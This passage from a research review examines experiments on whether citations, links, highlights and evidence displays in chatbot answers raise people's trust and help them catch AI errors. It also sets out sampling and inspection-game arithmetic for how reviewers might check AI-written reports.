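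The website searched Google for each answer after ChatGPT had written it and cited the top results, so ChatGPT had not used these sources. For some participants, the website replaced those results with links from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about cooking. Ding and colleagues call the first kind of citation "valid" and the second "random", but "valid" means only that the page came up in a search for the answer. The page might not have supported the answer.

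Average trust was 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. The researchers suggest that citations work as "social proof", a sign that somebody else endorses the answer, and that one may be enough.

Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%), and "checked" meant hovering over a numeral, not reading a page. Some of the hovering may have been accidental. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one, and five numerals are easier to hover over by accident than one. People therefore rated at least nine in ten cited answers without seeing any source's address. Since they gave lower ratings when they did check, the rise of about 0.4 points must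 come from the presence of the numerals alone.

A rise of 0.4 points is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings. It is also less certain than the published significance tests suggest, because they treat about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave ten. Someone who trusts one answer will probably trust the next. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the correct standard errors would be nearly twice as large (√(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9), and the effect of a valid citation would barely be statistically significant.

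### Do random citations also raise trust?

The comparisons in the paper do not establish the abstract's claim that the increase in trust held "even when the citations were random".

In the main analysis, which adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, a valid citation raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation, and trust was 0.27 points lower with a random citation than with a valid one. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with a random citation than with none. The unadjusted averages imply a difference of about 0.26 points, if the gap between valid and random citations was the same. Ding and colleagues report no test comparing random citations with none, and either figure could be due to chance once the repeated ratings are taken into account.

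Answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55 for trust, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). This suggests that a citation does little for trust once someone has seen that it is irrelevant. But the comparison leaves out the random citations that nobody checked, which were the great majority and are the ones the claim is mainly about.

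The experiment's design supports the claim better than its statistics do. A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until a participant hovered over it, so if an unexamined valid citation raises trust, an unexamined random one must raise it by the same amount.

This also makes the 0.27-point gap between valid and random citations hard to explain. Citations that nobody looked at cannot have caused it. If the gap came entirely from the roughly one in ten that people checked, those answers would have to score about 2.7 points lower, but checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Finding one random citation might have made people suspicious of later answers, but the researchers looked for a drop in later scores and found none. Much of the gap is probably a chance difference between the 87 people who saw random citations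 and the 110 who saw valid ones.

### Trust as the absence of monitoring

Ding and colleagues base their experiment on an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that to trust someone is, in part, to stop monitoring them. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't stay to watch the repair. On this view, being able to check a source can reassure people even if they never do, and checking it is a sign that they don't fully trust the answer.

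The data fit this account. Citations went with higher trust, while checking them went with lower trust. But the second result is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the citations and participants decided for themselves whether to check. There are at least three ways to explain it:

- People who already doubted an answer checked its citation.
- People checked out of curiosity, found an unhelpful or irrelevant address, and then lowered their rating.
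- Some people are both more sceptical and more inclined to check, whatever the answer.

Participants gave their ratings after they had the chance to hover, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether they formed their opinions before or after checking. Men, liberals and city dwellers checked more often than others, which is some evidence that personal characteristics matter. The analysis adjusted for these characteristics, but people can differ in scepticism in many other ways.

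Doubt and checking could each cause the other, and the direction matters in practice. If doubt leads people to check, anything that makes an answer look more trustworthy, including the source itself, will reduce checking. If checking leads to doubt, getting reviewers to open more sources would make them more critical of the text.

Baier's account is also awkward to apply to reviewers, because their job is to monitor, and a reviewer who trusts a report in this sense has stopped reviewing it.

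A small study of a real product had similar results to the experiment. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, to find information and make plans. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants did not feel a need to check them. When they did fact-check, they often used the same sources as Copilot, which would not expose a mistake in those sources.

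### Bad links and links that cannot be opened

In a randomized experiment with a large sample representative of the US population, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that links and citations increased people's trust in AI search answers even when the links and citations were incorrect or invented. This supports the conclusion about random citations from a separate experiment, but both experiments measured trust, not whether people made worse decisions.

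Warren and colleagues, whose survey of chatbot users is described earlier, also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions of the screenshot showed a correct answer and half showed a wrong one. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

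Some participants saw source icons under the answer, some saw a statement of the AI's confidence, some saw both and some saw neither. Nobody could open the sources, because participants saw only a picture of the conversation. The icons were in effect placebo sources, so any effect they had must have come from their appearance.

Source icons had little effect on whether people believed the answers. People who saw only source icons rated the accuracy of the answers at 3.79 out of 5 on average, on a scale starting at 1. This was not significantly different from the rating in any other group, including the group with no indicator. Trust was significantly higher with the icons than with a confidence percentage, but the icons did not differ significantly from any other condition. The type of indicator explained less than half a percent of the variation in people's judgements.

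This conflicts less with the result from Ding and colleagues than it seems to. Only about 1,000 of the 5,151 participants saw either source icons alone or no indicator. With groups that small, an increase in trust of a sixth of a standard deviation, as the numerals produced, could easily fail to reach significance after the usual correction for comparing many pairs of groups. Warren and colleagues also suggest that participants may have had less reason to pay attention to the indicators because they had no follow-up decision to make.

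More worryingly, people were poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over all the designs, they rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 and right ones at 3.78. A randomly chosen rating of a right answer would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a wrong one only about 55% of the time, ignoring ties. When participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust changed dramatically, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. They cared about accuracy but had little ability to judge it from the screenshot.

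In interviews before the experiment, one person said a link makes it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research", and another saw sources as proof. A link can give this impression even if nobody opens it, and the impression may be false, as the evidence on citations added after the fact showed.

### When people could open accurate sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people decided as well as what they thought. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One question concerned grains of rice doubling on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant believed its answer until a source revealed the mistake. Participants got the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those they had checked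 sources.

The main experiment included 308 American adults. Each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Theta was right half the time, though participants did not know this. Half its answers came with three links and half came with an explanation, so some had both and some had neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers told them not to search the web themselves.

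The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. This table gives the share of participants whose final answer agreed with Theta's:

| Theta's answer | Links | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Right | Yes | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | No | 78.2% | 82.8% |
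| Wrong | Yes | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, whereas links made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. When Theta also gave an explanation, as chatbots usually do, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six percentage points, compared with about ten without an explanation.

Even so, links raised people's confidence when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Fewer participants wanted to ask a follow-up question (47% instead of 65%), and participants thought Theta had justified its answer better. Some of the extra confidence was deserved, because some people had found the right answer in a source. But most participants still agreed with Theta's wrong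 answer, so many were probably more confident in a wrong answer.

People's attitudes in this experiment were therefore similar to those in the studies of trust, but their decisions improved. A researcher who measured only confidence and satisfaction would have concluded that links make people more gullible.

### How many participants opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 (61%) never clicked a link, 74 clicked in one, two or three of the four questions that offered links, and 45 clicked in all four. Participants opened at least one link for 25.8% of the answers that had links, and the 45 who clicked in all four questions account for more than half of these cases.

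When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they saw links but did not open them, and 19.5% if there were no links. Opening a source seems to have helped, but 63% of people who did so still finished with Theta's wrong answer. They may have read the wrong page, missed the relevant passage or misunderstood it.

It is less clear why people did better with unopened links than with none. When Theta was wrong, links raised the share of right answers by about eight percentage points. People opened links in a quarter of these cases, so opened links account for about 4.4 points (0.25 × 17.5) and unopened links for about 3.5 (0.75 × 4.7). Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from cases in which nobody had read a source.

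Perhaps people learned something from the links without clicking, or thought longer because the links were there. Selection could also explain part of it, since people chose when to click, and someone who already suspected the right answer may have felt no need to. For the same reason, reading the source may not account for the full difference between 37.0% and 24.2%. The comparison between answers with and without links is more reliable because the researchers assigned the links at random.

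The sources in the experiment also had a good chance of helping. Kim and colleagues found that all the links were real and relevant to the question, and that the pages tended to be accurate. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link could find information that contradicted its answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer for this reason. The researchers warn that irrelevant pages or broken links would presumably not help and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

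People may also wrongly reject answers that have no sources. In their comments, 29 participants said they had rejected an answer because Theta gave no links. Missing sources were not a sign of error in this experiment, so this rule would have led people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what they measured, whether people could open the source, and whether the source could contradict a wrong answer. Another pair of experiments helps to separate these explanations. For *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses website visits. Hovering over a number in an answer shows how the chatbot calculated it. When the answer is that 31.3% of mobile shoppers in South Africa abandoned their carts, the display shows that this is the 67.3% who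 put something in a cart minus the 36% who reached the checkout.

Law and colleagues recruited 90 online participants for each experiment and showed them claims with this kind of citation, with computer code or with no explanation. In the first experiment, all the claims were correct, and participants rated them as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims contained planted errors, and participants rated these as less accurate with citations than with either code or no explanation.

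| Experiment | Access to the source | Could it expose a wrong answer? | Measure | Effect of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering showed an address | Rarely | Trust | Up by about 0.4 out of 10 |
| Warren and colleagues | None | No | Perceived accuracy and trust | No significant difference from no indicator |
| Law and colleagues | Hovering showed the calculation | Yes | Perceived accuracy | Up for right claims, down for wrong ones |
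| Kim and colleagues | Clicking opened the page | Usually | Final answer | More right answers accepted, fewer wrong ones |

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement, since confidence and decisions moved in different directions when Theta was wrong. It cannot explain all of it, because Law and colleagues asked for ratings rather than decisions, and their participants still became more critical of wrong claims.

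Whether the source can expose the error seems to matter more. In both experiments where sources improved people's judgement of wrong answers, evidence that could contradict the answer was available. Readers can seldom tell that an answer is wrong from the web address behind a numeral, and never from a picture of an icon. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there are only a few experiments and they differ in their tasks and participants.

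Sources probably help less with some errors than with others. A reader who opens an accurate page can discover that the AI misreported it, but if the page is wrong and the AI reports it faithfully, opening it will only make the reader more confident in the error.

Whether sources do more good than harm also depends on how often people open them. Theta's users avoided 19.5% of its wrong answers when it gave no links, and 37.0% when they opened a link. Suppose for simplicity that reading the source caused this whole difference. People opened a quarter of the sources in that experiment. At that rate, sources would do more harm than good only if people avoided fewer than 13.7% of the errors when they left the source unopened, because 0.25 × 37.0 + 0.75 × 13.7 ≈ 19.5. They avoided 24.2%, so there was no sign of harm.

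If people open only 1% of the sources, as with Google's AI summaries, the threshold rises to 19.3%. At that rate, even a slight tendency to believe an answer because it has a source would outweigh the benefit of checking.

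## Which ways of showing a source help people catch errors?

People can use a source to catch an error only if they read the right part of it, so how the source is displayed matters a lot. Researchers have compared several displays, mostly with online participants, students or patients and rarely with professional reviewers. Some displays helped people catch errors, while others made them faster but worse at catching errors.

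### Making a check worth the effort

People often accept a wrong answer because checking it would take more effort than it seems worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between doing a task alone, checking the AI's answer and accepting it without checking. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, people will check more often if a display makes checking easier or if getting the right answer matters more to them.

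Suppose 10% of statements are false, as in the earlier calculation, but a check catches only three-quarters of them. If the reviewer would spend ten minutes to avoid approving a false statement, each check is worth 45 seconds of their time (0.1 × 0.75 × 600). They should make a check that takes 30 seconds and skip one that takes a minute. A display that cuts the time from 60 seconds to 30 therefore leads the reviewer to check. Cutting it from five minutes to two saves more time per check, but the reviewer still skips the check because two minutes is longer than it is worth.

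Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced how often they did so in the largest mazes, which take much longer to solve alone. Drawn routes also worked better than written directions such as "left, up, right", which are harder to follow. People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them more money.

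Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reach a similar conclusion from earlier experiments. They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the AI's answer. They reviewed results for 29 tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Most of the explanations listed the factors that had influenced the AI, which does not show whether its answer is right. The explanation let people verify the answer in only five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. People working with the AI also did better than either alone in three other tasks, but they did so even without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the match between verifiable explanations and better decisions is weaker evidence for their argument.

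Finding a good source for a statement may take hours, but checking the statement against it takes much less time. Sources are more useful for confirming statements than for refuting them, however. If a source does not support a statement, the citation is bad, but the statement may still be true, and another source may support it.

### Whole documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three displays in an experiment. They used a language model to extract facts from three news articles about threatened animals, then replaced about 30% of its answers with plausible false ones. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut their attacks on a rare bird's nests from 53% to 22%, and the researchers replaced this with a 35% rise in breeding success.

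The 162 participants, all Americans recruited online, judged 15 answers each. A third of them could open the whole article, a third could open the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third could open an AI's explanation of the answer.

| Display | False answers caught | True answers rejected | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
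| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds |

The first two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were false. The times cover only answers that participants judged correctly.

Overall accuracy was 86% with the article, 83% with the passages and 81% with the explanation, and these differences could be due to chance. But people who saw the explanation missed more than half of the false answers, significantly more than either of the other groups. Their overall accuracy was similar because they rejected hardly any true answers, so comparing overall accuracy alone would have made the explanation look like a harmless way to save time.

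People shown passages instead of the full article took 28% less time, with no significant loss of accuracy. They rejected more of both the true and the false answers, so the passages do not seem to have made them better at telling the two apart. At these rates, someone reviewing a report with 36 good statements and four bad ones would catch about three of the bad ones with either the passages or the article, but would wrongly reject about six good ones with the passages and about three with the article.

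A reviewer willing to spend ten minutes to avoid one false statement should still choose the passages. If 10% of statements are false, a check with the passages is worth 48 seconds of the reviewer's time and takes 33. A check with the whole article is worth 44 seconds but takes 46, and one with the explanation is worth 24 but takes 25. Only the check with the passages is worth more time than it takes, provided that sorting out a wrongly rejected statement takes less than about 105 seconds.

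The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed that AI to justify every answer, true or false. Although it sometimes objected to false answers, participants usually got an argument for the answer instead of the independent check they had reason to expect. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might help people more. The result is good evidence against showing an AI's argument for a statement in place of its source.

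The rates in the table also apply only to people who use a display, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had opened too little of the supporting material and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. A reviewer who ignores the display would catch far fewer errors.

### Links that speed up checking

Highlights can save time too. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with at most two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw coloured highlights that linked facts in the answer to the same facts in the question, and the others saw the same answers without highlights. Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer on average, 24% less than the 62 seconds taken by those without.

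Students shown highlights accepted 84% of right answers, compared with 79% without highlights, but they caught 55% of wrong answers, compared with 72%. Students varied so much that the difference in accepting right answers could easily be due to chance. The difference in catching wrong answers probably isn't, if the two groups were about the same size.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve overall accuracy in practice, because AI systems are usually right. By their figures, this holds if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and people judge 1,000 answers. With highlights, they would reject about 51 fewer correct answers but accept about 17 more wrong ones. Overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%, but the share of errors they missed would also rise, from 28% to 45%. Highlights are therefore worth using only if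 missing an error is less than three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, and for a drug dose or a legal precedent, missing an error is likely to be much worse than that.

The highlights probably misled students because they show where the AI got its facts but not whether it combined them correctly. If a problem asks for the cost of five tickets at $12 each, an AI could highlight the right numbers but add them instead of multiplying, and answer $17.

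*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes a related display, in which references link parts of a text to the data behind them. People in its study needed 1.98 minutes to check a text with these links and 2.50 minutes without them, a saving of 21%. They also found the task easier with the links and felt slightly more confident. The highlights saved about as much time, but people missed more errors with them, so speed and confidence are poor evidence that a display helps people catch mistakes.

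### Links that expose the mistake

Links can help much more when they lead to a passage that contradicts a false statement. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed people medical records next to AI-written summaries. When readers pointed at a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the record was highlighted. In one example, the summary said the doctor had asked for tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the linked passage described the blood pressure as stable.

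Kambhamettu and colleagues analysed answers from 20 people, mostly members of a hospital's patient and family council. When the summaries of records contained real AI errors, people answered 70% of questions about the records correctly with the links, compared with 12.5% without them. When experts had already corrected the summaries, the difference was smaller (90% against 75%) and could be due to chance.

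However, the questions were about the false passages and required readers to resolve the conflict between summary and record. A reviewer has no such prompt and must notice which of 40 statements needs checking. The experiment shows that links help people settle a doubt they already have, but it is weaker evidence that links would lead them to question the right statement.

The links also need checking. An AI created them, and medical experts who inspected 159 found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 wrong. Each summary had about 150 words and each record about 300, yet the experts typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check one pair and propose corrections, or roughly 40 to 90 seconds for each of the summary's 16 or so links. They worked in Microsoft Word, and the interactive display might have been faster. Still, careful checking by professionals can take much longer than checking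 in online experiments.

The calculation behind a number can expose a mistake too. In the experiments on website data by Law and colleagues, described earlier, a panel showing the calculation was already open beside each claim, so participants did not even have to point at anything. These are the average ratings from the second experiment, in which four of the ten claims were wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate):

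| Display | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Computer code | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Calculation in plain steps | 2.8 | −2.2 |

People rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the right ones without an explanation, but separated the two almost perfectly when they saw the calculation. The code contained much of the same information as the calculation, but many participants had little or no programming experience. One who missed the errors wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

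The experiment cannot show how much seeing the calculation helped, because the display also marked every error in red. One wrong claim was that 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70 came from email, when this was the figure for all ages. The analysis had left out the step that selects the age group, and readers may well overlook a missing step unless something points to it. The researchers knew which claims were wrong, so the red marks were always right. Real software would miss some errors and flag some correct claims, and people who relied on its marks would repeat its mistakes.

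### Evidence on the same screen

Opening a web page interrupts reading, so designers can put the evidence next to the AI's answer instead. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a fact-checking experiment with 208 online participants. Each participant saw eight claims, with an AI's verdict on each and two documents that opened on the same screen when clicked. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

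In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 61% of participants never clicked a link. Convenience probably explains part of this difference, but the tasks also differed, and participants in the fact-checking experiment may have felt that more was at stake.

Participants still used the AI's verdict in 36% of the cases where it was wrong, and declined to use it in 27% of the cases where it was right. All of them could open the evidence, so the experiment does not show how much it helped them. Declining was also easy, because choosing "do more research" did not require them to do any.

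About 56% of participants who saw an explanation quoting the evidence opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation. Yet the explanation did not make participants significantly more likely to use wrong verdicts. Explanations did harm in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, but there the explanation replaced the source. Here participants could compare the explanation with the documents, and some wrote that this helped them spot faulty reasoning.

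An early version of the experiment hints at an even stronger effect. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues first asked a few volunteers to judge whether the claims were true or false, with no time limit. The volunteers often focused on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added the time limit and changed the question so that participants would pay attention to the AI's verdict. That change made sense for a study of AI advice, but reading the evidence and ignoring the AI's opinion of it would be close to ideal for a reviewer.

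### Changes in trust and changes in behaviour

PaperTrail, the interface that marks unsupported claims, lowered researchers' trust in the AI but not the amount of its text they kept. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured this amount by edit distance, which counts the characters a person adds, deletes or replaces. Participants liked the idea of the detailed breakdown but found it cluttered the screen.

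Edit distance is a crude measure of error correction. Changing "4.2" to "2.4" fixes a serious mistake with two edits, while rewriting a clumsy but true sentence may take 50. The researchers could therefore have corrected more errors with PaperTrail without visibly changing the average edit distance, but the result provides no evidence that they did.

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals, including journalists and filmmakers, developed scripts about climate change with an AI that quoted research documents. In one version, software underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how well its words matched the source. With the colours, participants pointed at a citation or quotation an average of 21.4 times, compared with 3.5 without them, and their trust in the AI rose from 4.6 to 5.1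 out of 7.

The sixfold rise is less impressive than it sounds, because 525 of the 555 times participants pointed at something in the coloured version, it was an underlined quotation, and pointing at quotations did nothing in the plain version. Participants pointed at the numbered citations, which both versions had, less often in the coloured version (about 1.2 times per participant) than in the plain one (3.5 times). The average number of documents they opened rose from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be due to chance.

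The colours directed attention to the right places. Participants pointed at poorly matched quotations about 3.2 times each and at well-matched ones 0.9 times. The software gave 84 of 1,340 quotations a yellow or red line, and Xu and colleagues checked these by hand and found that 79 were faulty. But they did not measure whether participants removed the faulty quotations from their scripts. A green line could also reassure people too much, because it shows only that the words appear in the source, not that they support the statement.

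### Forcing people to stop and think

Some designs make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, rather than making checking easier. The system may delay the AI's answer or explanation, or prompt people for their own judgement before showing the AI's. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool to prompt people to think before they accept its answers. It made people accept fewer wrong AI answers but also fewer right ones, so part of the effect was a general reluctance to agree. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that wants people to enjoy its product has a reason to avoid these designs, even if they work.

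A pause before reviewers can accept a statement works best if they can use it to check the source. Suppose accepting a statement takes five seconds and checking it takes 46, a difference of 41 seconds. If the system blocks acceptance for 30 seconds but shows the source in the meantime, checking takes only 16 seconds longer than waiting to accept. If the source isn't available during the pause, the reviewer has to wait and checking is no easier. Either way, 30-second pauses in a report with 40 statements add up to 20 minutes, even if every statement is correct.

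Reviewers who have already seen the AI's answer may find what they expect in the evidence. If they first read the source and write down what it shows, they can compare their own independent reading with the AI's. But this takes far more work than confirming a sentence, and doing it for a whole report would come close to writing the report again.

A milder version shows the evidence first and the answer afterwards. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for food scientists, who can inspect the facts the AI has retrieved before they see its answer. In a preliminary study with an ordinary chatbot, five students had tended to anchor on the answer and trust the tables of evidence too much. Six people with food-science experience then tried the new system, inspecting evidence before revealing the answer and tracing some discrepancies back to their causes. This shows that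 experts can work this way, but the study had too few participants and no comparison group to show whether they catch more errors.

Fok and Weld expect cognitive forcing to work well with evidence that is easy to check, because forcing demands more effort from people and such evidence reduces the effort needed. This is plausible, but the food-science study is too small to test it.

### Excerpts that support a statement only when read alone

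A short excerpt is quick to check, but the omitted text may change its meaning. Suppose an AI writes that windmills may never produce as much energy as it took to build them, and supports this with the excerpt "may never generate enough energy payback". The excerpt fits the statement, and software would find it word for word in the source.

In the full sentence, which appears in the materials of the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, this applies only to "poorly placed windmills", while "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less". Someone had turned the passage into an internet meme claiming that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them. A reviewer who checked the statement against the short excerpt would have found a match and approved a misleading claim. The reviewer might then defend it more confidently than if they had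 not checked.

Showing the whole sentence solves the windmill problem, but other cases need much more context. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, in which the special effects "wowed" the writer. The writer later complains about weak characters and ends by calling the film terrible. Even the whole first paragraph would mislead a reader who stopped there. By contrast, one sentence from a trusted biography is enough to confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, because the rest of the book is very unlikely to contradict it.

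Excerpts are therefore safest for facts that a source states in one place. They are riskier for summaries, general claims that may have exceptions, and comparisons. Fok and Weld illustrate the problem with comparisons using another maze puzzle, in which the AI has to say which of three exits is closest. Drawing the path to one exit does not help much, because people need to see all three paths to compare them. Similarly, a passage about one drug's success cannot show that it is the most effective drug available.

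The experiment by Irons and colleagues partly tests this objection. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with all three displays. For answers that combined information from several places, such as the main finding or the threats to an animal, people did somewhat better with the whole article than with three passages, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). On these harder answers, the passages made people less willing to accept what the AI said, apparently because the excerpts were incomplete.

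But this does not settle the question, because the researchers did not look for the dangerous passages, those that seem to confirm a false answer when read alone. They had only asked an AI for answers that were incorrect according to the article, such as a study location in Canada instead of Scotland. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues thought their participants were fairly alert to evidence taken out of context, but warned that people may find such evidence harder to spot in longer or more complex documents.

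Showing the passage within the full document, as the medical display did, can reduce the risk without making people read everything. At 250 words a minute, reading a 100-word paragraph takes 24 seconds, compared with about five seconds for a 20-word sentence. In the extra 19 seconds, a reader would find a qualification in the next sentence, but not one in a later chapter.

Another option is to search for evidence both for and against the statement. PaperTrail lists relevant claims from the source papers that the AI's answer left out, though this adds to the clutter that participants disliked. Irons and colleagues note that in earlier fact-checking experiments, AI explanations that gave both sides reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. Both approaches depend on the software finding the omitted or opposing evidence. When somebody asked the food-science chatbot why spinach is good for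 gout, it failed to look up spinach, and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table. Lee and colleagues conclude that people cannot verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

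## Does every statement need checking, and can software do part of it?

The best reply to the evidence on low checking rates is that nobody needs to check everything. Attached sources could still protect readers if a few people check them and report what they find, if somebody checks a sample, or if the prospect of a check makes the writer more careful. Software might also do some of the checking.

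### What a sample reveals

Suppose again that a report has 40 statements and the sources of four don't support them. A reviewer who opens ten sources at random has about a 70% chance of opening at least one of the bad four:

1 − C(36,10)/C(40,10) ≈ 0.70

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that all ten come from the 36 good statements. Checking ten statements at three minutes each takes half an hour. A more casual reader, who has a 10% chance of opening each source, has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of opening the source for at least one of the four bad statements.

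These figures assume that a reviewer who opens a bad source always notices the problem. In the earlier calculation, the reviewer found the right passage in 80% of sources and saw the mismatch in 75% of those cases, and so caught only 60% of the bad sources they opened. At that rate, the chances fall to 49% for the sample of ten and 22% for the casual reader.

Finding one bad statement shows that the report is unreliable but leaves most of the errors in place. A sample of ten contains, on average, only one of the four bad statements. For a 90% chance of including all four, the reviewer would have to check 39 of the 40. A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if every check is perfect, finding no bad statements in a sample of ten rules out, with 95% confidence, only the possibility that ten or more of the 40 are bad.

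A reviewer can catch more bad statements with the same number of checks by sampling each report first and checking the rest only if the sample contains a bad statement. This works if bad statements cluster in certain reports, as they seemed to in the medical answers that Wu and colleagues tested. Suppose each report has 40 statements, and one report in five has four bad statements while the others have none. If the checks are perfect, sampling ten statements per report takes about 14 checks per report on average and catches 70% of the bad statements, whereas 14 random checks in every report would catch 35%. If every report had four bad statements, the same method would take about 31 checks per report and still catch 70%, but 31 random checks would catch 78%.

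Sampling is most useful for judging the AI system as a whole. An organisation that receives 100 such reports a month could check one random statement from each in about five hours, compared with 200 hours for all 4,000 statements. If 10% of statements are bad, the estimated error rate would usually fall between 4% and 16%. That is accurate enough to decide whether to keep using the system, but checking the sample would correct only about ten of the 400 errors.

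Many casual readers are also more likely to find a bad source between them than one is alone. If ten people read the same report and each opens a random 10% of the sources, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them opens a bad one. If each opens only 1%, the chance is 33%. But the other readers benefit only if the person who finds the error reports it and somebody corrects the text. An AI answer with a single reader doesn't get these additional checks.

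### When the prospect of a check deters

Game theorists study deterrence with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to follow a rule and another decides how often to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple version for companies that handle personal data. An auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and recognises a deficient one 80% of the time, so the probability of catching any particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ = 0.69 over three annual audits. The company complies if compliance costs less than the fine and other losses multiplied by the probability of detection.

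*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that improving the detection rate matters more than adding auditors, but its formula does not show this. Perfect recognition would raise the chance of detection in one audit from 32% to 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. The conclusion depends on a separate claim that automated checks cost almost nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a human who writes with AI. Suppose the writer needs three minutes to verify a source, 10% of unverified sources are bad, and reviewers open 10% of sources and recognise 60% of the bad ones they open. A writer who doesn't verify a source then has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006 probability of being caught. Verifying it is worthwhile only if being caught is worse than losing 500 minutes (3 ÷ 0.006), or about a day's work.

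Some conferences impose far heavier penalties. ACL, the computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026 after human experts confirmed that the papers cited nonexistent works. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, treats such references as a violation of its code of ethics and also rejects the papers. The risk of losing months of work should persuade most authors to look up their references. But these penalties are for fabricated references, so an author who cites a real paper that doesn't support the claim has much less to fear.

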